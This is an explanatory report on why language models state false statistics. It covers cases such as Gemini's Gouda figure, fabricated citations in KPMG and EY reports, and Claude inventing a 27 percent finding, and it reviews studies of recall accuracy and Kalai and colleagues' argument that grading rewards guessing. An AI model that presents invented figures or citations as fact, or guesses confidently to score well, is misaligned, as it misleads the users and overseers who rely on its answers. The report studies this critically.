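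Accounts of who wrote the figure changed within days. Hake's post led people to treat the figure as an AI invention. Jerry Dischler, the head of Google's cloud applications, replied that it was "not a hallucination", because Gemini draws on the web and several websites gave the same figure, including Cheese.com, which cited no source. A Google spokesperson later told Ivanova that Gemini had relied on a website that was wrong. WPR's *Wisconsin Cheese Mart featured in national Super Bowl ad* reports that the shop's owner, Ken McNulty, also said the figure came from another website.

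Roth's *Google faked Gemini AI output in Super Bowl ad* then compared the advertisement with an archived copy of the shop's website. The same description of Gouda, including the figure, had been there since at least August 2020, and Google did not launch Gemini until 2023, so Gemini cannot have originated the claim. Gizmodo concluded that Google had reused the shop's text, which would mean that the demonstration was staged and the model wrote nothing. Futurism allowed for another possibility, that Gemini did produce the description but copied the shop's old page word for word, which would mean that it repeated a falsehood. The archived page fits both explanations.

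Dischler was therefore right that Gemini had not invented the number, but its presence on several websites was no evidence that it was true. McGraw Hill's *Google Corrects Its AI Super Bowl Ad Before the Game* (2025) notes that Google removed the number before the broadcast, and the ad instead called Gouda "one of the most popular cheeses in the world". McNulty says he asked for the change, and he also removed the figure from his own site. Ivanova found that Google searches for Gouda's popularity now returned a warning that the figure was inaccurate, which used the advertisement as its example.

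### KPMG's sources and EY's $200 billion

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on companies around the world that supposedly serve customers with "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations in 2026. Only five pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 apparently referred to real sources but had altered titles, authors or dates, and the remaining 12 were too vague to match with any source.

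GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and false citations, and its investigation ends by inviting readers to try it. The company claims that the software catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations, but concedes that it also flags sound ones it can't verify online. It gives no figure for what share of its flags are correct. Its commercial interest matters less here because it published its verdict on each citation, along with the closest real source where it found one. Outside confirmation comes from the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, which told the Financial Times that KPMG's descriptions of their AI use were wrong, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

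A claim can be true even if its citation is bad. GPTZero checked whether the 33 sources it could identify supported what KPMG wrote. Its published verdicts add up to 12 sources that did, 7 that partly did and 14 that did not. It classed 16 of the citations as hallucinated, but 6 of those led to a source that fully supported the claim. Only one of the five accurate citations did. A reader who checked only whether KPMG's sources existed would have rejected some supported claims and accepted some unsupported ones.

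Few of the errors were false figures. Most were about what a company does. For instance, KPMG said a Japanese railway had AI agents, based on a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. In one passage, the numbers of users and health professionals for Doctolib, a medical booking service, seem to date from 2022.

The claim that drew the most attention, credited to "KPMG research", was that 55 percent of chief executives rank AI as *their top* investment priority. In KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, 71 percent called AI *a top* investment priority. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* presents this as KPMG contradicting its own data. GPTZero was more careful and said there might be an explanation. The wording suggests one, since an executive with three top priorities could count towards the 71 percent but not the 55. The 55 percent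 figure is unsupported without the survey question behind it, but nobody has shown that it is false. News sites and chatbots have since repeated it.

KPMG removed the report. In a statement printed by City AM, the firm says it is reviewing how the report came to be published and expects staff to have a person validate content and verify sources. KPMG does not concede in the statement that a language model wrote the false passages. GPTZero infers that one did from the pattern of the errors, such as consistently paraphrased titles, and from its own AI detector.

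In May 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* series covered a report by the consulting firm EY Canada on fraud in customer loyalty programs. The report's summary values the global market in loyalty points at $200 billion and puts the share of points that go unused at 30 to 50 percent. Six pages later, the report gives $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. By EY's own percentages, all points together would then be worth between $400 billion and $667 billion, so at least one of the two valuations is false.

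GPTZero then tried to trace the figure. EY supported the larger claim with a McKinsey report that does not exist. A blog post on the website Financial IT, published six months before EY's, cites the same nonexistent report and also puts the value of idle points at more than $200 billion. EY's source for the size of the market was a broken link to a Forbes article, though a different Forbes article from 2020 uses the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy". The number was therefore in circulation before EY used it, and people came to use it for a second quantity, as they did with Eric Schmidt's 5 million terabytes.

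Two other figures in EY's report also seem to have real sources. The report states that 72 percent of loyalty programs have experienced fraud or theft and credits this to two different companies, but the number seems to come from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. The report also gives an 89 percent rise in attacks, dated "since 2019" in one place and from 2018 to 2019 in another, and a real index of fraud partly confirms the second version. EY withdrew the report, said it was reviewing the circumstances and added that no client's project was involved, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*.

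### A 27 percent finding and 12,210 arrivals

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude invented a finding when the researcher Sam Illingworth asked it to summarize one of his own papers. Claude answered that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that he and Kirsten Jack had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and studied what the poems revealed about people's views of environmental change. The 27 percent figure appears nowhere in the paper, and there is no correct value to replace it because the study was qualitative and did not measure memory. Claude also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018.

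Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper. Anyone else could have caught it by searching the paper for "27", but the summary gave them no particular reason to. He made the false finding public himself, as a warning in his own newsletter, so there was no publisher to correct it.

Another false figure came from a calculation. From mid-July 2026 the British fact-checking organization Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. One question asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most of the chatbots gave correct figures, but on 4 August Google's Gemini answered 12,210. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, describes how the fact-checkers worked out where this came from:

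14,526 arrivals up to 1 August − 2,316 arrivals in July = 12,210

The subtraction is correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August. The answer therefore covered January to June plus one day in August, and was too high by the number of people who arrived that day. To explain the error, the fact-checkers had to find the two published figures that produce 12,210.

In the same test, several chatbots gave an out-of-date figure of £8.86 for the weekly allowance for some asylum seekers. The rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025, but Gemini and Claude sometimes presented the old one as current.

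### Why the cases give no error rate

Each of these errors became public because someone caught it, whether the paper's author, a researcher who opened the earnings reports, or a company that sells detection software. Such people rarely see the wrong figures in private conversations. Nobody knows how many correct answers the models gave for each wrong one, either. GPTZero automatically scans consulting firms' reports and writes up the bad ones, so its investigations can't show how common bad reports are. Easily checked errors are probably overrepresented too, since it's easier to check a figure against a company's public accounts than to check a world total for cheese, which isn't public.

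False citations have attracted more attention than false figures. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after reviewers found that at least 6 of its 67 sources did not exist, as iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations in Official Documents* reports. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* describes similar findings about four reports from PwC Middle East.

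Fabricated citations are also easier to count, because a program can look up each citation in an index of published work. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports two such counts by researchers at Columbia University. In the medical database PubMed, one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained fabricated references, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The second count, a review of 21.6 million citations in science, engineering and computing papers, found them in one paper in 435 for the first three months of 2026.

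No comparable index of true figures exists. Full Fact avoided part of the problem by fixing its questions in advance, but 22 questions, many of them about British public life, are too few to estimate a general rate.

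## How accurate are the statistics a model recalls from memory?

Official statistics allow a much larger test than Full Fact's 22 questions. Agencies publish a value for every quarter or country, so researchers can ask a model for hundreds of figures and measure the error in each. Two teams did this for the US economy in 2025. One found that a model's growth figures were typically off by a percentage point or more, while the other found near-perfect recall in a different model.

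### Eighty years of US figures

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from June 2024. They asked it for four US statistics for every quarter since the 1940s: growth in real GDP (the economy's output, adjusted for inflation), consumer price inflation, the unemployment rate and growth in industrial production. The model had no search tool and received no data with the question, so it answered from memory. It wrote out its reasoning first, and a second request to a model extracted the final figure. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

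In early trials the model often gave a range or no answer at all, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to require a single number and told the model to estimate if it was unsure. The results show how accurate the model's figures are when a user insists on a number, but not how often the model would have abstained if the prompt had allowed it.

The paper measures accuracy by the *root mean squared error*. To calculate it, one squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

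RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

Each e is the gap in percentage points between the model's figure and the official one, and n is the number of quarters. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 points have an average of 2 but a root mean squared error of about 2.6.

The table gives this error for each decade, measured against the latest revised statistics. Growth in GDP and industrial production is annualized, meaning it is how much each would grow in a year at a single quarter's pace.

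| Decade | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 4.37 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 3.68 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 3.12 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 2.36 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.60 |

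For unemployment in the 2010s, the model's error is less than 0.1 points, and the government rounds the monthly rate to the nearest 0.1. For growth, the error is more than a point, in a decade when the economy usually grew by about 2 percent a year. The model's growth figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. These errors are for averages of ten answers, which cancel some of the random variation, so a user who asks only once should expect somewhat larger errors. Repeated answers about growth in the same quarter had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

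The errors are smaller for more recent decades, perhaps because the internet holds more text about them. Crane and colleagues warn that the reason could also be that the US economy became steadier after the early 1980s. Even a model that merely gave a smoothed average of nearby quarters would have done better once the real numbers fluctuated less.

Accuracy fell again just before the model's knowledge cutoff in April 2024. For most of the four statistics, the error roughly doubled over the preceding year, probably because people had not yet written much about those months. The model gave figures for quarters after the cutoff, as far ahead as 2027. It treated these as forecasts in its written reasoning, but once extracted, they look no different from recalled figures.

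A full answer that Crane and colleagues included in the slides for a talk shows how a guess can look like a statistic. Asked about the first official estimate of growth in the last quarter of 1945, the model reasoned that the war had ended in August, that economies usually contract after a war and that early estimates tend to be moderate. It settled on a range of −2 to −5 percent and gave the midpoint, −3.5. The full answer makes clear that the model was estimating, but a reader who saw only "−3.5" could not tell. The study has no first estimates from the 1940s to compare the figure with, and the model noted that quarterly growth rates were not widely used then, so the statistic may never have existed.

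### A growth rate between two published ones

The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's economic growth within weeks, then revises it as more data arrive. Economists call this first estimate the *first print*. Newspapers report first prints prominently and mostly ignore revisions. A model's training text contains both versions, often without a date to tell them apart.

To find out whether the model mixed them, Crane and colleagues took its answers about revised growth for every quarter from 1980 to 2019. They then used a regression to find the fixed mix of the two published figures that came closest to those answers overall, with weights that had to add up to 1:

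model's figure ≈ 0.592 × revised figure + 0.408 × first print

Suppose the first print was 2.0 percent and the revised figure is 3.0:

0.592 × 3.0 + 0.408 × 2.0 ≈ 2.6

If those are the only two estimates, the government never published 2.6, and a model that gives that figure has blended the two. When the team asked for the first print by name, the answers moved towards it, but the revised figure still influenced them. The weights shifted to 0.656 on the first print and 0.344 on the revised figure, which gives about 2.3 in the same example.

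These weights are averages over 160 quarters and can't predict a single answer. Even the best mix typically missed the model's figure by 1.4 points, more than the gap between 2.0 and 3.0 in the example. When the researchers stopped requiring the weights to add up to 1 and allowed a constant, the formula fitted better. It gives 3.1 for the same example, higher than either published figure, because the model tended to overstate growth. Adding the first print to a formula that already contained the revised figure modestly raised the share of variation explained in the model's answers, from 71 to 74 percent.

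The paper does not resolve whether the model blended the first print and the revised figure within single answers. The regression uses the average of ten answers, so if the model answered 2.0 four times and 3.0 six times, the average would be 2.6 even though no single answer was blended. The weights would also look similar if the model recalled the first print for some quarters and the revised figure for others. The study is good evidence that the model failed to keep the two versions apart, but weaker evidence that it combined them within one answer.

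The model may also have mixed data from neighboring quarters. In another version of the test, Crane and colleagues told it not to use any data from after the quarter in question. They then compared its errors with the surprise in the next quarter's growth, which is the actual figure minus the professional forecast. If the model followed the instruction, its errors should be unrelated to that surprise. A simple comparison showed no relation, but one appeared after the team adjusted for current growth, past growth and the forecasters' expectations. Each unexpected point of growth in the next quarter then went with an answer about 0.16 points higher for the years since 1990, excluding 2020, and 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989. The effect disappeared when they analyzed 1960 to 2024 as a single period, and they call the evidence preliminary.

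The model's recall of publication dates was similarly imprecise. The team told the model to assume it was 5pm on a given day in 2014 or early 2015 and asked for the latest month for which a statistic was available. Its answers were usually consistent with the true release date to within a few days. On 20 percent of days, though, most of its answers for at least one of the 13 monthly statistics named a release that had not yet come out. A prompt that made the model less cautious about naming new releases led it to give fewer outdated answers but name more releases too early.

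### Near-perfect recall in GPT-4o

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and got much better results. They asked for monthly or quarterly values from January 1990 to September 2023, just before the model's cutoff, again without search. The average size of the error was 0.03 percentage points for unemployment, 0.04 for inflation and 0.15 for GDP growth. For the monthly change in US jobs, a volatile series, the average error over the last 108 months rounded to 0.00.

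The model's accuracy fell sharply after its training cutoff, which shows that it was recalling these figures rather than estimating them. The average error rose to 0.95 points for growth, though on only six quarters, and to 0.26 points for unemployment. When told to ignore everything after 2010, the model still placed growth on the correct side of 2.5 percent in 98 percent of the later quarters, compared with 40 percent of quarters after its real cutoff.

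GPT-4o declined to answer some kinds of questions about periods after its knowledge cutoff more often than others. It always gave a number for growth, inflation, unemployment and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds. For the closing level of the S&P 500 stock index, it gave no figure for 62 of the 354 trading days after the cutoff, and its answers for the rest were off by an average of 17 percent. It declined to give almost half of the month-end share prices requested for seven large technology companies after the cutoff.

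The model's recall was also uneven within the period it had learned about. Its average error on jobs figures was 66 percent over the whole period since 1990, but close to zero in the last nine years. Its month-end share prices were off by an average of 0.4 percent for Meta and 36 percent for Apple. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that this is because older data are sparser in the training text, and Apple's price history is much longer than Meta's. When they included the two previous months' prices in the question, the error for Apple dropped to 6 percent, so a failed recall doesn't prove that the model never learned the number.

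The two studies agree fairly well on unemployment. They disagree about growth, and several differences between them could be responsible:

- Lopez-Lira and colleagues report the plain average of the errors, which is always lower than or equal to the root mean squared error. For errors of an ordinary spread it is about a fifth lower, far too little to turn 1.07 into 0.15.
- They asked for the earliest estimate of growth, which newspapers repeat most. When Crane and colleagues asked for that version, their error for the 2010s fell from 1.07 to 0.55 points. For the 1990s, however, it was higher than the error for revised growth, at 1.36.
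- The models differed, and so did the prompts. GPT-4o had to provide a precise answer and a confidence score. Claude had to reason step by step, which in the 1945 example led to an estimate built from general history. It may have done the same for quarters whose figures it could have recalled directly.

Crane and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and suspect that the difference in models or prompts caused it. Neither team ran its prompt on the other's model, so nobody can separate the two effects. Random variation is an unlikely cause. Lopez-Lira and colleagues set GPT-4o's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero, and Crane and colleagues found that doing the same with Claude barely changed its growth figures. Until somebody tests both prompts on both models, an error rate measured with one model and prompt is a poor guide to the error rate with another,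 even for the same statistic.

### Richer and poorer countries

US growth and unemployment are among the most widely reported statistics in the world. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, tested less familiar ones by asking 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, maternal mortality and the share of people with electricity, in about 200 countries. They measured the error by this formula, where *a* is the model's figure and *b* the World Bank's:

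error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

An error of 0.5 means that either the model's answer or the true value is twice the other. The average error was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. If the true value is 100, an error of 0.480 means the model answered 52 or about 192. Accuracy varied by region for all 20 models and was most often lowest for sub-Saharan Africa.

Part of the error comes from the test. The prompt did not name a year, and Moayeri and colleagues compared the answers with a three-year average, so a correct figure for one year could count as slightly wrong. They also left out abstentions and answers from which their software could not extract a number. Neither choice explains the gap between rich and poor countries, which they also found when they named a year. Accuracy depended heavily on the statistic, and error was lowest for population, at 3.6 percent.

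The cause of the gap is uncertain. The World Bank publishes the same tables for every country, and the errors had little to do with a country's population or total GDP. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the training text contains less about some countries. A rich country's unemployment rate appears in thousands of news stories as well as in the World Bank's table, so this explanation would fit the statistical argument that models make errors on facts that their training text doesn't repeat.

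Some answers named the World Bank as their source, although the prompt asked for only the number. The average error across 650 such answers was 0.465, so a citation did not indicate that the figure was accurate. One of these figures was off by a factor of almost exactly ten.

The models tested in WorldBench are now obsolete, but the geographic gap persists. *ListQA* (2026), which asks models for lists of facts from Wikipedia, found that every model family it tested did worst on Africa and Asia. Its questions are not specifically about numbers. Because 78 percent of them concern North America, the overall score hides most of the difference between regions.

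### What current models get right, get wrong and leave unanswered

Both studies of US statistics used models from 2024. The best evidence on 2026 models comes from general tests of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, which the company Artificial Analysis still runs. It has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and business, which models answer without search. Unlike the Federal Reserve prompt, its instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

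The answers are short and exact, such as names, dates, places and numbers, but Jackson and colleagues do not report how many questions ask for a number. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. The grader, another language model, is supposed to mark "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. Its instructions are not entirely consistent about rounding. Under them, 100.2 million is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partly correct when the reference answer is 28 million.

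The test produces three scores. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, they are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model did not get right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent. That description can't be correct, because the two figures add up to 142 percent. The model gave wrong answers to 88 percent of the questions it did not get right, which is about 41 percent of all questions.

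In November 2025, only 3 of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with 33, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it with 44. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the new set with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

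A model can get a higher net score by knowing more or by guessing less, and the score alone does not show which. For some models, the published scores are enough to calculate the underlying shares. The percentages below are rounded, and rows from different question sets are not directly comparable.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% |
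| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but about one in four of its definite answers was wrong (22 out of 90), compared with about one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice for someone who wants as many correct figures as possible and can check each one. Anyone who cannot check would do better with Gemini 4 Carbon.

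A related Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. Its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and left most of the others unanswered or only partly answered. GPT-5 guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer, although it was instructed to say so.

These percentages do not carry over to everyday questions about statistics. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions and kept those that were hard for leading models, so errors are more common than they would be for simpler questions, such as the population of France. Many of the sources came from English-speaking countries, and models probably make more errors on similar questions about the rest of the world.

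### With search

WorldBench tested Command, a model from Cohere, on the same questions with and without search. Search reduced the model's average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between the country income groups with the largest and smallest errors from 0.15 to 0.02. This suggests that the missing figures for poorer countries were available online but the model had not retained them. Even with search, the average error was large, equivalent to answering 77 when the true value is 100. A later section describes Google's experiment in connecting a model directly to a database of such statistics.

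Newer models also score higher with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports results from FACTS, a group of tests with separate parts for answering from memory and using search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent from memory and 83.8 percent with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 77.7, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 and 73.2. Because the two parts are separate tests, search alone may not explain the differences. The scores measure only accuracy, so Claude's 30.6 percent from memory could reflect many wrong answers or many abstentions.

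With web search, a model can look up the latest official figures instead of recalling them. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate 16 US statistics every hour before their release. As a check, they let the models continue for five days afterwards, and the estimates quickly settled on the official value. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could evidently find a new headline number once it was released. Older figures may be harder to look up because the web contains both the first published values and later revisions, and a search for growth in some quarter of 1994 can return either.

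## Why does a model state a precise number it does not know?

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and his fellow researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and added a year, which the question had not asked for. The years they gave were 2002, 2005 and 2007, but he completed the dissertation in 2001.

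OpenAI's 2025 paper, which reports both tests, gives two explanations for such answers. The first, which rests on a mathematical proof, is that a model trained to predict text will get some facts wrong even if every sentence in that text is true. The second, an argument about incentives, is that the tests developers use to compare models score a guess higher than "I don't know", so later training doesn't remove the guessing. Kalai and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026.

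### Errors from error-free text

The proof is about *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict its training text and becomes a *base model*. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything, or recited a random document from error-free training text, would never state a falsehood. But it would be bad at predicting new text, which is what a base model is trained to do.

A four-step proof shows that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones.

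1. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model gives each text a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the errors.
2. Build a sorting test. Half of its items are true texts, drawn as often as they occur in real language. The other half are errors picked at random, all equally likely.
3. Use the model to sort them. A text gets the label "valid" if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, short for "is it valid".
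4. Compare wrong labels with wrong statements. A false text labeled "valid" has a probability above 1/|E| in the model but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. True texts labeled "invalid" all have low probabilities in the model. If the model's probabilities are sound overall, its low-probability texts must together be about as common in its output as in real language. The true ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest must be errors.

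Together these give the bound:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the share of real language that those texts make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the gap were large, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made that correction.

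Suppose a user asks for a percentage to one decimal place. There are 1,001 possible answers from 0.0 to 100.0, and one is right. If the model has no information at all, it gives each a probability of 1/1,001. That is below the cutoff of 1/1,000, so it labels every answer "invalid", which is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half. The share of wrong labels is 0.5, and δ is zero because no answer lies above the cutoff:

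err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/1,000 − 0 = 0.999

The model's actual error rate is 1,000/1,001, which also rounds to 99.9 percent.

Real models usually have some information. Annual growth rates cluster around a few percent, so a guess is often close. The proof ignores this and treats 2.4 and 40 as equally wrong when the true rate is 2.3. The paper acknowledges that its framework doesn't distinguish errors by size, which matters more for numbers than for names.

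Statistically, writing a number one digit at a time is not the cause. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, that learning to predict whole texts and learning to predict next tokens are the same objective. A system that composed whole sentences at once would face the same bound, although predicting token by token may cause additional errors in practice.

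### Statistics that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from regularities in text, but no regularity reveals how many books a small town's library lent in 1987. For arbitrary facts like this, the authors tie the error rate to the *singleton rate*, the share of training statements that are the only mention of their fact:

sr = |S| / N

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training statements. For example, 100 statements about obscure statistics might include 20 that are the only mention of their statistic and 80 that cover another 20 statistics four times each. The singleton rate is then 20/100, so a base model should give wrong answers to at least roughly 20 percent of questions drawn from the same source.

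The theorem calculates the singleton rate by dividing the number of facts stated exactly once by the total number of statements, including repeats. If a text covers 100 different statistics, with 20 mentioned once and 80 mentioned five times, it contains 420 statements and the singleton rate is less than 5 percent. The papers' example, in which "20% of birthday facts" appear once, could refer to 20 percent of the different facts or 20 percent of the statements.

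The errors need not be in the 20 statistics that appear once, since a model can memorize something it saw a single time. The count of those statistics is used to estimate how many others the model never saw, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a visitor to an island records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. About one in five of the next birds will probably belong to a species not yet on the list.

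The full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For N = 100, the third term is greater than 6, so the bound is negative and proves nothing, and the example with 100 statements only illustrates the idea. With 100 million statements, the same singleton rate, 1,000 wrong answers per question and a δ of zero, the bound is 0.20 − 0.002 − 0.015, or about 18 percent. A companion result shows that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues add that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

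Neither paper estimates the singleton rate for real statistics. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of posts about someone's lunch might contain one-off facts. By contrast, training text mentions capital cities so often that their singleton rate is zero and the bound is uninformative. US growth rates are closer to capital cities than to lunches, so one-off facts can't explain the growth figures that Claude apparently blended from first and revised estimates.

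Titles of published papers also appear repeatedly, on publishers' sites, in CVs and in other papers' references, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Some wrong numbers have a similar cause. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out before answering, counted correctly.

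### False figures in the training text

The proof assumes that the training text is true. Real training text contains false statements, which models learn to repeat. These *imitative falsehoods*, a term that Kalai and Vempala credit to Lin and colleagues (2022), have a different cause from invented numbers. For example, a model that predicts web text well will learn to produce the misquoted figure of 5 million terabytes for the size of the internet, and a better predictor will produce it more reliably.

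More training text of the same kind doesn't help, because it may contain more copies of the error. Developers can filter the text or later train the model against particular falsehoods. According to OpenAI's 2025 paper, later training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers are less likely to correct an obscure wrong statistic, because someone has to notice it first.

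### Why guessing survives later training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that its proof applies only to base models, while the public uses models that have been through *post-training*. In this stage, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn high ratings or scores. The bound allows a model to avoid errors if it is badly calibrated in the proof's sense, as a model that always abstained when it didn't know would be. A trivial example is a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable, despite the title of the 2024 paper. Post-training moves models away from calibration. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

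*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models guess when they could abstain because of how they are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model whose guess has probability *p* of being right can expect *p* points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing never has the lower expected score. Of the ten influential tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

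Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose training data and methods by these scores and so end up favoring models that guess. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the claim about developers is harder to establish. Neither paper compares models that differ only in how developers scored them during training, and OpenAI acknowledges that the tests do not directly cause hallucinations.

According to the paper, neither hallucination tests nor web search removes the incentive to guess. Hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards, where a few of them could not outweigh all the others. Web search cannot find facts that are not online, and a model that finds nothing still scores higher by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

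### Charging for wrong answers

The authors' remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the cost in the question. They call this an *open rubric*. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above a confidence of two thirds.)

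| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Giving 75 percent credit for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 in its net score, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50 percent.

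No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues observe that a wrong load limit for an elevator does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Stating the threshold lets the same model guess in a quiz and hold back elsewhere. But they acknowledge that people asking ordinary questions rarely say how much harm an error would do. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess when a user asks for last year's growth rate without stating one.

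### What happened when researchers stated the penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The table's accuracy columns give the share of correct answers when the question stated no scoring rule. The score columns give the average points per question when the question stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

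| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score | Score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

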